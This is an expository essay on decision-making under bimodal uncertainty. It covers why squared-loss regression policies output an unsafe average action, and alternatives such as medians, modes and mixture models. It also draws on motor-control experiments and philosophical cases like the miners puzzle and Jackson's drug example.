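# Choosing actions under bimodal uncertainty: why averaging can be unsafe and what the alternatives do

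## Squared loss and the average action

An agent acts under bimodal uncertainty when it must choose one action and its evidence points to two separate groups of actions, with little or nothing in between. For example, a car that comes up behind a parked lorry can pass on the left or on the right. The problem is studied in decision theory, control engineering and robot learning. Engineers often train controllers to minimise an average squared error, and the action that minimises it is the average of the candidates, which for the car means driving straight on. Researchers have asked when that average does harm and what a controller could do instead. It could pick the likelier group, draw from the groups at random, give more weight to bad outcomes, wait for more information, or settle on one side and stay there. The answers depend largely on whether both groups are acceptable or there is a single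 right action that the agent cannot yet identify.

A policy, or controller, is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. In behaviour cloning, engineers obtain a policy by recording experts at work and training a neural network to reproduce the recorded actions. The loss measures how badly the network's output misses the expert's action, so lower is better. Because experts may act differently in the same situation, a single output may not match them all. Training therefore minimises the expected loss, which is the average loss over the possible expert actions, weighted by their probabilities. Liu's course notes, *Imitation Learning*, give the usual objective for a policy that outputs one action as the squared distance between the expert's action and the policy's output, averaged over the recordings. A policy trained this way is a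 regression policy.

Suppose that an obstacle blocks every lateral offset between -1 and +1 metre from the centre of a lane. Experts pass it at -2 metres (left) or +2 metres (right), each with probability one half. The mean, median and mode are standard ways to summarise such a distribution by a single number. The mean is the probability-weighted average, here 0. A median is a value with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. A mode is a value at which the distribution peaks, and this distribution is bimodal because it has two peaks. For a bell curve the mean, median and mode coincide, so a controller can output any of them with the same result. Here they do not all coincide, and the mean lies at the centre of the obstacle.

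### Why squared loss gives the mean

Write Y for the target action, m for its mean and a for the policy's output. The miss Y − a equals (Y − m) + (m − a). Squaring this sum produces the two squares and a cross term, 2(Y − m)(m − a). The cross term averages to zero, because Y − m averages to zero and m − a is a fixed number. What remains is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (a − m)²

where E stands for the expected value and Var(Y), the variance, is the expected squared distance of the target from its own mean. The variance does not depend on a. Only the second term responds to the choice of output, and it vanishes when a = m. Lecture notes from MIT reach the same result by calculus: the expected loss is a quadratic in a that rises without limit in both directions, and its derivative is zero only at the mean.

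In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) showed that a sufficiently flexible network trained with squared loss on unlimited data learns to output the conditional mean, which is the mean of the targets for each particular input. The remaining loss is the average variance of the targets around that mean. When an action has several components, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, the same split holds for each component and the losses add up. Bishop also warned that the average of several correct values may not be correct, and proposed mixture density networks, which output a weighted mixture of bell curves instead of a single value.

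Because the average is conditional on the input, a regression policy averages only over actions that experts took in situations with the same input. If the camera shows a cyclist on the right, and experts always pass such a cyclist on the left, the distribution of actions for that input has one peak and the average is harmless.

*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) divides the remaining loss into a part from variation within each mode and a part from the distance between modes. Suppose the experts who pass on the left scatter around -2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and those who pass on the right scatter around +2 metres with the same standard deviation. The within-mode part is then 0.04 and the between-mode part is 4, so about 99 per cent of the remaining loss is due to there being two routes. Longer training cannot reduce the remaining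 loss, because the policy is already at the minimum.

The size of the loss also doesn't show that there are two routes. Bishop pointed out that least squares cannot distinguish a bell curve from any other distribution with the same mean and variance. If drivers cross a wide, empty airfield with offsets that follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the expected squared loss of an output a is 4 + a², the same as on the road with the obstacle. But on the airfield, driving straight on is the most typical action.

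Liu makes the same point in terms of likelihood. Minimising squared loss is equivalent to fitting a bell curve of fixed width to the experts' actions and reporting its centre. A larger network can compute that centre as a more complicated function of the input, but this does not fix the problem, because the network still outputs only one centre for each input.

### The numbers for the obstacle

An offset of 0 misses every target by 2 metres, so its expected squared loss is 4. An offset of +2 matches half of the targets exactly and misses the other half by 4 metres, so its expected squared loss is 0.5 × 16 = 8. The offset of 0 therefore has half the expected squared loss of either safe pass, even though it causes a crash.

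This example is familiar in the driving literature. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes training data in which drivers pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and notes that a plain squared loss leads to driving forward into it. *E0* (2025), a paper on robot control, derives the conditional mean and illustrates it with the same collision.

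The mean action can cause a crash even when the experts are not evenly split. If 60 per cent go left and 40 per cent go right, the mean is -0.4, and the car still hits the obstacle. If a share p goes left, the mean is 2 − 4p, which falls on the obstacle whenever p is between one quarter and three quarters. At p = 0.8 the mean is -1.2, so the car clears the obstacle by 20 centimetres, but along a line that none of the experts chose.

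*E0* generalizes too far in claiming that the mean of several separated peaks must land in the gap between them, where experts almost never act. If actions at -2, 0 and +2 are equally likely, their mean is 0, which is the middle peak. If there are two peaks of very unequal weight, the mean can fall within the spread of the heavier one. The claim holds for two narrow peaks of comparable weight, the case considered here.

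The same paper measured how far the mean action lies from the nearest peak in human demonstrations from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot manipulation tasks. For each of 10,000 recorded states, the researchers gathered 30 similar states from other demonstrations of the same task, sorted the action sequences that followed into two clusters, and computed the distance from the mean action to the nearer cluster. On a normalised scale, the distance averaged 0.37 in the third of states with the least multimodal actions and 0.55 in the third with the most. Some of that rise is geometric, because pulling two clusters apart also moves their mean away from both unless one holds nearly all the weight. The procedure also imposes two clusters on every state, even where there may be only one sensible action. The figures therefore show that the mean action is often some way from what demonstrators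 did, but not how often carrying it out would have spoiled the task.

### Absolute loss and zero-one loss

Other losses have other minimisers. Absolute loss is the distance between output and target. Moving the output a small step to the right increases the loss by that step for every target on the left and reduces it by the same step for every target on the right. Moving toward the side with more probability therefore lowers the expected loss until the two sides balance, which happens at a median. Zero-one loss is 0 for an exact hit and 1 for any miss. Its expected value is one minus the probability of a hit, so the best output is the most probable value, the mode. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, present the results for the mean, median and mode together, restricting the mode result to quantities that take separate,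 countable values.

The choice of loss function can change which forecaster scores best. In a simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) compared forecasters of a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. One knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean. Another reported 0.05 every day. The first had a clearly lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the second had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) because the median of these prices lies well below their mean.

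The table gives the expected losses for the obstacle under three mixes of expert behaviour.

| Experts' offsets | Output | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at -2, 50% at +2 | 0 (crash) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| | -2 or +2 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 60% at -2, 40% at +2 | -0.4 (crash) | 3.84 | 1.92 | 1 |
| | -2 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| | +2 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 49% at -2, 2% at 0, 49% at +2 | 0 (crash) | 3.92 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
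| | -2 or +2 | 7.92 | 2 | 0.51 |

Minimizing absolute loss gives the median, which is a safe pass at -2 with the 60/40 mix, but this solution is fragile. At equal weights, every offset from -2 to +2 has an expected absolute loss of exactly 2, so hitting the obstacle scores the same as passing it. A very small probability in the middle makes matters worse. Suppose 2 per cent of the recordings come from drivers who braked and stayed in their lane, with a recorded offset of 0, while the rest divide evenly between left and right. Now 49 per cent of the probability lies on each side of 0, and 0 becomes the only median. Any central share has this effect, however small, as long as neither side holds half of the total. The drivers who braked were safe because they had stopped, but a policy that copies their offset and keeps its speed is unsafe.

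Zero-one loss gives a safe pass in all three mixes, but if offsets can take any real value, the probability of matching one exactly is zero and every output has an expected loss of 1. The standard remedy counts an output as a hit if it falls within a small window around the true offset, and then shrinks the window. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents the mode as the limit of this procedure. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2016) showed that the best output doesn't always approach the mode. Its counterexample is a density with its highest point at a sharp cusp at 0, followed by a row of ever narrower plateaus of nearly the same height. At every window width in the sequence the paper uses, the window captures more probability over some plateau than over the cusp, so the best output never approaches 0. The paper also gives a condition on the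 distribution that rules out such cases. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler proved the stronger result that no loss function has the mode as its minimiser for all continuous distributions, even if only those with a single peak are considered.

For a controller, choosing the window's width is probably a bigger problem than the theorem. With a tolerance of half a metre, the best outputs on the road lie within half a metre of -2 or +2, and all of them clear the obstacle. But if the tolerance is 2.5 metres, an offset of 0 counts as a hit on both targets and has zero loss.

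### Two meanings of "minimising the mean"

All of these losses measure distance to something an expert did. Decision theory defines loss more broadly. In the classical setting that Gneiting reviews, the loss L(a, o) is the monetary or societal cost of taking action a when outcome o occurs, and the best action, known as the Bayes act, minimises the expected loss. The action and the outcome can be different kinds of things, such as a steering angle and the position of an oncoming van. Forecasting is the special case in which both are values of the same quantity and the loss penalises the gap between them.

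The phrase "minimising the mean" can therefore describe two different procedures. One minimises the mean squared distance to a target action, which gives the average action. The other minimises the mean true cost, where the true cost of an action is the harm or expense it causes. Suppose hitting the obstacle has a true cost of 100 and a clean pass has a true cost of 0. The expected true cost is then 100 at an offset of 0, and 0 at -2 or +2, so minimising it takes the car past the obstacle on one side or the other. Both procedures take an expectation, so it is the squared distance that steers the car into the obstacle. A regression policy is never given the figure of 100, because the experts in the recordings never crashed and the training objective contains no term for crashing.

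The two procedures agree if the true loss is the squared distance to the right action. A heating controller may come close to this if discomfort grows roughly with the square of the temperature error.

Minimising expected true cost takes no account of how the outcomes are spread. Suppose the driver on the road has a third option, to stop and wait, with a fixed cost of 10. Passing has no cost 99 times in 100, but once in 100 times a hidden car is coming the other way and the cost is 900. The expected cost of passing is 9, so passing is preferred. If the cost of the collision rises to 1,000, the two options tie at 10, although waiting always has a cost of 10 and passing occasionally has a cost of 1,000. Distinguishing between them requires a measure that depends on more than the mean, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a specified worst fraction of outcomes.

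## When the average of two good actions is a bad action

Squared loss leads to an unsafe action only under certain conditions. The argument has four premises:

1. Training selects the action by its squared distance to a target action.
2. At one and the same observation, two widely separated targets are both probable.
3. The policy can output only a single action, or a distribution with a single peak.
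4. The true cost is high between the two targets.

The single output that minimizes expected squared distance is the mean. With two probable targets, the mean falls in the gap between them, and the action is unsafe if the true loss is high at that point. The loss may be high in only part of the gap. For the car and the obstacle, the mean falls in that part only if each side has more than a quarter of the probability.

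### Removing the premises one at a time

If training minimises the true loss instead of the squared distance, the best single action is to pass on one side, even though both sides remain equally probable.

The premise requires two probable targets for a single observation, so recordings with many left passes and many right passes may not satisfy it. Whether they do depends partly on what engineers include in the observation. Suppose drivers go right because of a road sign they saw 100 metres earlier. Only one route is probable if the policy's input includes the sign, but if the input is just the current camera image, the same recordings contain both routes for one observation. How often trained controllers face such observations is an empirical question.

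Restricting a policy to a single peak can be unsafe even when the policy acts at random. Suppose engineers train a policy to output the bell curve that makes the recorded offsets most likely, and the car then draws its offset from that curve. With equal numbers of passes at -2 and +2 metres, the best-fitting curve is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2 metres. About 38 per cent of the draws fall within a metre of the centre, on the obstacle. A policy that outputs a mixture of two narrow curves can avoid this, but it still needs a rule for choosing an action from the mixture.

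Finally, the gap may be harmless. If the "obstacle" is a painted marking that cars are allowed to drive over, the mean offset is as safe as the two offsets the experts chose.

### Convex sets and a two-joint arm

Whether averaging is safe depends on the shape of the set of acceptable actions. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. A disc is convex, but a ring is not. If the acceptable actions form a convex set, any weighted average of them is also acceptable. If the set is not convex, some point between two acceptable actions is unacceptable, and the mean will fall on that point if experts split between the two actions in the right proportion. Averaging is therefore guaranteed to be safe exactly when the set is convex. Some averages are still acceptable without convexity. For example, passes at -2 and -3 metres average to -2.5 metres,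 which clears the obstacle.

A set can be non-convex even if it is a single connected piece. For example, a gripper might be able to pick up a mug at any point on its rim, which is one unbroken curve. If demonstrators choose points evenly around the rim, the average is the middle of the opening, where there is nothing to hold.

A robot arm provides an example that is easy to compute. The arm moves in a plane and has a shoulder, an elbow and two links of length 1. If s is the shoulder angle and e is the turn at the elbow relative to the first link, the hand is at

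x = cos s + cos(s + e), y = sin s + sin(s + e)

With joint angles of (0, 90) degrees, the first link lies along the x-axis and the second points straight up, so the hand is at (1, 1). With (90, -90), the first link points up and the second runs parallel to the x-axis, and the hand is again at (1, 1). Averaging the two settings gives (45, 0), which straightens the arm and points it directly at the target, but the hand reaches (1.41, 1.41), which is 0.59 too far.

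The two solutions bend the elbow by equal amounts in opposite directions, so an even average straightens it and puts the hand 2 units from the shoulder. The hand overshoots a target r units from the shoulder by 2 − r, which is negligible near the limit of the arm's reach but 1.5 when r is 0.5. An uneven mix of examples helps only a little. If three quarters of them use (0, 90), the average is (22.5, 45) and the hand still overshoots (1, 1) by 0.43.

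Averaging can be safe even when a problem has many solutions. Suppose two motors push the same cart and must supply 10 newtons between them. The settings (2, 8) and (8, 2) both work, and so does their average, (5, 5), because the solutions form a straight line. Vijayakumar's lecture slides, *Learning with Distal Teachers*, state that a network can learn an inverse with several solutions only when the mapping is convex in the output space. The "only" is slightly too strong, because an average can also be a valid solution by luck, but this isn't guaranteed.

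### Jordan and Rumelhart on learning to reach

Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart analysed this problem in 1992, in work on how a learner can discover which commands produce a desired result. A forward model predicts the result of a command, such as where the hand goes for given joint angles. An inverse model supplies the command for a desired result, such as the joint angles for a desired hand position. *Feed-forward networks as internal models* (Hoffmann, 2005) describes the simplest way to obtain an inverse model, which Jordan and Rumelhart called direct inverse modelling. The robot tries random commands and records the results, then a network trains with the results as inputs and the commands as targets. If different commands lead to the same result, the network averages them.

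No human demonstrator is involved here, so the problem doesn't depend on experts disagreeing. More practice doesn't remove it either. Jordan and Rumelhart pointed out that the non-convexity sets a lower limit on the error of any direct least-squares method.

Their solution was to measure the error at the hand instead of at the joints. The learner first trains a forward model. It then connects the inverse model to the forward model, so that a desired position goes in at one end and a predicted position comes out at the other, and trains the combination to make the two positions match. During this second stage the forward model stays fixed and only the inverse model changes. In Vijayakumar's notation, each correction to the inverse model's weights w is proportional to

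(∂u/∂w)ᵀ (∂y/∂u)ᵀ (t − y)

Here t is the desired hand position, y is the position reached and u is the command. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. It starts with the error in hand position, uses the forward model to convert that error into joint movements that would reduce it, and then converts those movements into the weight changes that would produce them.

This method trains on the error in the hand's position instead of the distance to a target action. By that measure, (0, 90) and (90, -90) both have zero error, while the straight arm has a squared error of 0.34. If the learner starts with the arm straight, however, the correction is exactly zero, because small turns of the joints move the hand sideways and the miss lies along the arm. If the elbow is even slightly bent, the corrections increase the bend until the hand reaches the target. The solution the learner finds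 therefore depends on where it starts. Vijayakumar's slides also show how to express a preference between solutions by adding a penalty on the squared size of the command. For this arm, the penalty favours (0, 90) but causes a small miss.

The slides list other remedies. Engineers can train only on data from a convex region, which for the two-joint arm would mean discarding every recording with a negative elbow angle. Vijayakumar notes that this is usually very hard. Engineers can also change the representation of the problem, search for a good command with the forward model, or learn the joint distribution of commands and results.

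### Ghahramani's three cases

In *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, Ghahramani (1994) noted that when the possible outputs for an input form a non-convex region, the least-squares answer may fall outside it. He instead fitted a mixture of bell curves to inputs and outputs together, then used it to calculate the distribution of outputs for a given input.

He tested it on a simulated arm with three joints and links of length 1, 1 and 0.5. He trained each method on 1,000 pairs of hand positions and joint angles, then used it to reach for 200 test positions. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the desired and reached positions.

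| Method | Error at the hand |
|---|---|
| Network trained with squared loss | 1.211 |
| Mixture of 60 bell curves, output is the overall mean | 1.128 |
| Same mixture, output is a random draw | 0.247 |
| Same mixture, output is the mean of the most probable curve | 0.134 |

The fully extended arm is 2.5 units long, so the first network typically missed by almost half the arm's length. The last two rows show that the mixture had captured the separate solutions, but taking its mean, as in the second row, lost almost all of the benefit. Giving a policy the capacity to represent several peaks is therefore of little use if engineers then average what it has learned.

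Ghahramani found the same pattern in a model of the vocal tract. The learner received a vowel's three lowest resonant frequencies and had to infer the position and constriction of the tongue. Averaged solutions produced vowels that were off by about 170 hertz, compared with 16 hertz for the mean of the most probable curve. The model's multiple solutions come from symmetries in its shape rather than from redundant parts like the arm's extra joints.

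In a third case, the problem came from incomplete training data. Two objects stood in a simulated room with four sensors, but each training example gave the location of only one of them. The fitted distribution put relatively high probability at both true locations. Ghahramani argued that ordinary regression would always place a single object somewhere between them. He also noted that the two-peaked result is ambiguous. Under the model's assumptions, it describes one object whose location is uncertain, although there were two objects, and the training data alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

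### Convex costs and Jensen's inequality

Actions are often better or worse by degrees, and Jensen's inequality covers this case. A cost function C is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a curve shaped like a cup. For a convex cost and a random action A,

C(E[A]) ≤ E[C(A)]

The loss from the average action is therefore no higher than the average of the actions' losses. Suppose that the ideal room temperature is 20 degrees and discomfort equals the squared error. Settings of 20 and 24 give discomforts of 0 and 16, which average 8, while a setting of 22 gives only 4. Someone who can't tell which setting is right therefore does better on average by choosing 22 than by picking one of the two at random, although 22 is still worse than 20.

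If the cost is convex, an action between two others is never worse than the worse of the two. Assuming that the cost is higher between the targets than at either of them therefore means assuming that the true cost is not convex. The obstacle example fits this assumption, since the costs at -2 and +2 average 0 and the cost at their midpoint is 100.

The squared loss used in training is convex regardless of what is on the road. By Jensen's inequality, the midpoint of two different actions therefore has a lower squared loss than the two actions have on average, even when taking the midpoint action would cause a crash.

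### A dispute about averaging opinions

The same inequality appears in a debate over whether people should move their opinions towards the average of a group. For any set of numerical guesses, the squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses. The political scientist Scott Page calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. If people disagree at all, the average guess has a lower squared error than the individual guesses have on average, and some take this as a reason to be modest about their own opinions.

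The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *The Error of Crowds* (2007) that the result is an algebraic identity that depends on measuring error by its square. He imagined students who lose marks in proportion to the square root of their error. Their professor tells them that they have all erred in the same direction. Suppose that one guess is too high by 1 and another by 9. The penalties are 1 and 3, which average 2. The average guess is too high by 5, for a penalty of about 2.24. These students would do better to adopt a random classmate's guess than the average.

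The example depends on the professor's hint. If one guess were 4 too high and the other 4 too low, each would have a loss of 2 and their average would have a loss of 0.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has replied that the objection relies on a non-convex error function, and that error functions are convex most of the time in practice. The second claim is plausible for guesses about a quantity, though it is an empirical claim and square-root penalties are possible. It is much less plausible for physical actions such as steering. How bad a steering angle is depends on what is in the car's path, and when there are solid objects around, a bad angle will often lie between two good ones.

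Yudkowsky's example is also milder than the obstacle example. With a square-root loss, the average guess does worse than one of the guesses picked at random, but never worse than the worst guess. Driving into the obstacle is worse than either of the actions averaged.

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on *The Error of Crowds*, argued that people should average their probabilities instead of their point estimates, then choose the option with the highest expected utility. One reason he gave was that an average of point estimates depends on which quantity people estimate. If two people estimate the side of a square room at 1 and 3 metres, the average side is 2 metres, which implies an area of 4 square metres, but the areas implied by their separate estimates are 1 and 9 square metres, which average 5. Similarly, the average of the robot arm's two joint settings misses the target, while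 the average of its two hand positions is exactly on it.

Yudkowsky granted that this was a fair defence of deferring to a group, but not of the argument from squared error. Hanson's procedure also works for the car. Two advisers who disagree about whether the left side is clear can average their probabilities rather than their steering angles, and the car then takes the side with the lower expected loss.

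### The error function people use when aiming

Experiments on human movement have tested how people weigh errors of different sizes. *Motor control is decision-making* (Wolpert and Landy, 2012) explains how choices can reveal a loss function. For example, one pair of throws might miss by 2 centimetres each, and another pair by 1 and 3 centimetres. Squared loss is lower for the first pair (8 against 10), absolute loss is 4 for both, and square-root loss is lower for the second pair (2.73 against 2.83).

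In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert applied this idea to aiming. They controlled the skew of people's errors, so that many small misses on one side came with a few large ones on the other. The more heavily people weigh large errors, the further they will shift their aim to reduce them. Körding and Wolpert inferred that the loss rises roughly as the square of the error when errors are small, and more slowly than the square when they are large.

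So squared distance describes fairly well how people treat small misses, but it becomes less accurate as errors grow. When two targets are far apart, any action must miss at least one of them by a large distance.

*Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* (Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart, 2015) reports that two different curves described the 2004 results well. One, the error raised to the power 1.67, is convex. The other, an upside-down bell curve with a width of 2.03 centimetres, is not convex because it flattens out until all large errors count the same.

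For two equally likely targets, these curves can lead to opposite choices. With targets 10 centimetres apart, the power curve has an expected loss of 14.7 at the midpoint and 23.4 at either target, so the midpoint is better. On the bell curve's scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss is 0.95 at the midpoint and 0.5 at either target, so picking one target is better. Under the bell curve, the midpoint is best only when the targets are less than about 4 centimetres apart, which is twice the curve's width.

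Sensinger and colleagues tried to tell the two curves apart by testing much larger errors. They asked 24 people to follow a moving line with a cursor controlled by electrical signals from the forearm muscles. The best-fitting power was 1.69, almost the same as before, while the width of the bell curve grew to 17.3 centimetres. They concluded that the loss does not flatten at some fixed size of error. That favours the convex curve and gives Demski's view some support for errors of aim, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the wider bell curve fitted the new data about as well as the power curve.

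The loss people minimise also depends on the feedback they receive. Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, shifted a cursor sideways by random amounts from a skewed distribution whose mean and mode were far apart. People who saw how far they had missed corrected for the mean, while those who learned only whether they had hit the target corrected for the mode. People who received both kinds of feedback still corrected for the mean and kept missing the target, even though each hit earned them money. People who could see the distance behaved much like a controller trained with squared loss.

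People can do better when the penalty for a bad landing is explicit. Wolpert and Landy describe a task in which people reached rapidly for a green circle that partly overlapped a red one. Touching the green circle won points and touching the red one lost them. Within measurement error, people chose aiming points that maximised their expected score given the natural scatter of their movements. The red circle corresponds to the obstacle, but participants knew the penalty for touching it, whereas a regression policy is never given that information.

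These experiments used skewed errors or a single target. An earlier study by Körding and Wolpert, *Probabilistic Inference in Human Sensorimotor Processing*, came closer to the two-peaked problem. Six people made 4,000 reaches over two days, with sideways shifts of the cursor that formed two separate groups. A model with two bell curves predicted their corrections better than a model with one (an average error of 0.14 centimetres against 0.19). So people can learn that a distribution has two peaks rather than assuming it has one. But on every reach they briefly saw a blurred cursor halfway, which gave them some information about the current shift. The study therefore does not show whether people without that information would aim for one of the peaks or for the middle.

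## Two acceptable actions, or one right action not yet known

Two peaks in a distribution over actions can mean two things. In the several-answers case, both actions are acceptable, as when a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side. In the unknown-answer case, only one action is right, and the agent does not know which. The best response differs between the two cases, even when the distribution is the same.

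Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the middle of the lane and is about to step left or right. The car can pass safely only on the side the pedestrian steps away from, and a single step does not clear the middle of the lane. If the pedestrian steps right with probability 60 per cent, the correct offset for the car is -2 metres with probability 60 per cent and +2 metres with probability 40 per cent. The experts' offsets had the same distribution when 60 per cent of them passed the obstacle on the left, but here it describes the agent's uncertainty about the world rather than drivers' habits.

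Let a collision cost 100, braking 6 and a clear pass 0. The table gives the expected cost of each action.

| Action | Obstacle (60% of experts go left) | Pedestrian (60% likely to step right) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0 | 40 |
| Pass on the right | 0 | 60 |
| Pick a side at random, left 60% of the time | 0 | 48 |
| Drive on at the average offset, -0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Brake | 6 | 6 |

For the obstacle, the action at either peak is acceptable, and braking would be slightly wasteful. For the pedestrian, passing on even the likelier side has an expected loss of 40, so braking is much better. If the agent assigns probability p to a side being clear, passing on that side has an expected loss of 100(1 − p), which is below the loss of 6 from braking only when p is above 94 per cent. This threshold depends only on the losses, not on the heights of the two peaks.

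Recordings of experts can look the same in both cases. Suppose the drivers could see which way the pedestrian was leaning, but the policy's camera image is too coarse to show it. Every driver passes on the clear side, so the recordings contain clean passes at -2 and +2 and no braking, just as they would if the drivers were passing a parked lorry. A policy that learned this distribution perfectly and sampled from it would hit the pedestrian 48 per cent of the time. Always picking the more common action would reduce that to 40 per cent, but no rule for choosing among the recorded actions would make the policy brake, because no expert needed to.

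### The miners and the doctor

Philosophers have discussed the unknown-answer case mainly through an example that Derek Parfit took from Donald Regan's 1980 work. In the version in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010), floodwater is about to enter a mine. Ten miners are all in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other and drown anyone there. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns.

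| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and they expect most moral views to agree, including those that don't count expected lives. Blocking a shaft would save more miners in expectation only if the rescuers were more than 90 per cent sure the miners were in it.

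Choosing the action most likely to be best can never lead the rescuers to block neither shaft, because they are certain that blocking one of the two would save more people. This rule amounts to zero-one loss, where only the action that turns out best counts as a hit. An engineer who graded the car this way would mark it wrong every time it braked.

Kolodny and MacFarlane give a second reason to reject the rule, which is that it ignores the size of the costs. A driver should not speed through a blind country intersection and risk a collision, even if there is very probably no car coming. If the hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, although the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. Similarly, reducing the cost of a collision from 100 to 10 in the pedestrian example leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, but passing on the likelier side now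 has an expected cost of 4 and is better than braking.

The miners example is a puzzle because a short argument seems to refute the obvious answer, that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in A or B, so the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by denying that modus ponens, the rule that "if P then Q" and P together imply Q, always holds. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) does the same, while Willer argues in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that a solution can keep the rule.

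In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) instead rejects the two "if" statements. On this view, rescuers who block A without knowing where the miners are take an irresponsible risk, and their choice remains wrong even after everyone learns that the miners were in A and it saved all ten. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that views of this kind make poor sense of advice. If an adviser who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers "No, you ought to block A", the adviser seems to be disagreeing with them rather than describing what they know. Both sides agree that rescuers who don't know where the miners are should block neither shaft.

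*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) retells a medical example that Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor named Susan has a patient who is equally likely to have condition A or condition C, and she cannot find out more. Drug A cures condition A completely but kills a patient with condition C. Drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either condition. If a complete cure is worth 100, an almost complete cure 90 and death 0, drugs A and C each have an expected value of 50, and drug B has an expected value of 90. Susan should prescribe drug B, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

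Philosophers call such examples Jackson cases. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe them as cases where the agent should choose an option she knows is not the best, because any other choice would be unacceptably reckless. The pedestrian example is a Jackson case because, whichever way the pedestrian steps, passing on the other side would have had no downside.

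### Averaging evaluations instead of actions

Braking, blocking neither shaft and prescribing drug B are each the best option because of their results, not because they look like compromises between two extremes. They therefore don't justify the regression policy, even though it also chooses something in the middle.

If the pedestrian is equally likely to step either way, averaging the two passes gives an offset of 0, the same as braking, but the penalty is 100 instead of 6 because the car keeps its speed. In the drug case, averaging the two risky prescriptions would mean giving half a dose of drug A with half a dose of drug C. This mixture is not drug B, and nothing in the example suggests that it would help anyone.

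Changing a single number can also make the middle option the wrong choice. If leaving both shafts open drowned six miners instead of one, it would save only four, while blocking either shaft would save five in expectation. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a variant in which an adviser knows more about how the water will flow. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal off A, sending all the water into B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide evenly. Blocking A is then certain to save nine miners, while blocking neither shaft will save either all ten or none.

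The rule for the unknown-answer case is therefore to average the evaluations of each action, not the recommended actions. Write s for a possible state of the world, p(s) for its probability, C(a, s) for the true cost of action a in that state, and a\*(s) for the best action in that state. The agent should choose the action with the lowest expected true cost, which is

Σ p(s) C(a, s)

Averaging the recommended actions instead gives

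Σ p(s) a\*(s)

The second formula contains no costs, and it includes only actions that are best in some state. Braking is not best in any state, so the formula leaves it out. Mode-seeking has the same limitation, because it selects the most probable of the a\*(s). Only the first formula compares braking with the other options.

The first formula also works when there are several right answers, where the two ways past the obstacle have equal cost. An agent that knows the true costs therefore doesn't need to work out which case it is in before acting. The distinction matters when the agent has only a distribution over actions, as a policy trained by behaviour cloning does. Such a policy can't apply the formula, because demonstrations don't include the costs.

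### Acting on one moral theory or averaging over several

People can also be uncertain about which moral theory is correct, and philosophers have proposed rules for acting under this uncertainty that closely resemble a controller's options. Each theory recommends an action, and the agent has a credence, or degree of belief, in each theory. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent follows the theory with the highest credence, which is a form of mode-seeking. A rival rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages the theories' evaluations of each action. An action's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory. The agent weights these values by credence and takes the action with the highest average.

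MacAskill and colleagues adapt Jackson's example to test these rules. In their version, Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne a welfare of 50 or Charlotte a welfare of 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's. In the table, an option's choiceworthiness is the total welfare it produces, with Charlotte's included only if it counts.

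| Action | Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | Charlotte's welfare counts fully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Anne the whole vial | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Give Charlotte the whole vial | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on either view but has by far the best average. An agent following My Favourite Theory won't split it, because splitting isn't the right action on either view. Neither will an agent following My Favourite Option, which means taking the action most likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that both rules are reckless and that the agent has to weigh how much is at stake on each view.

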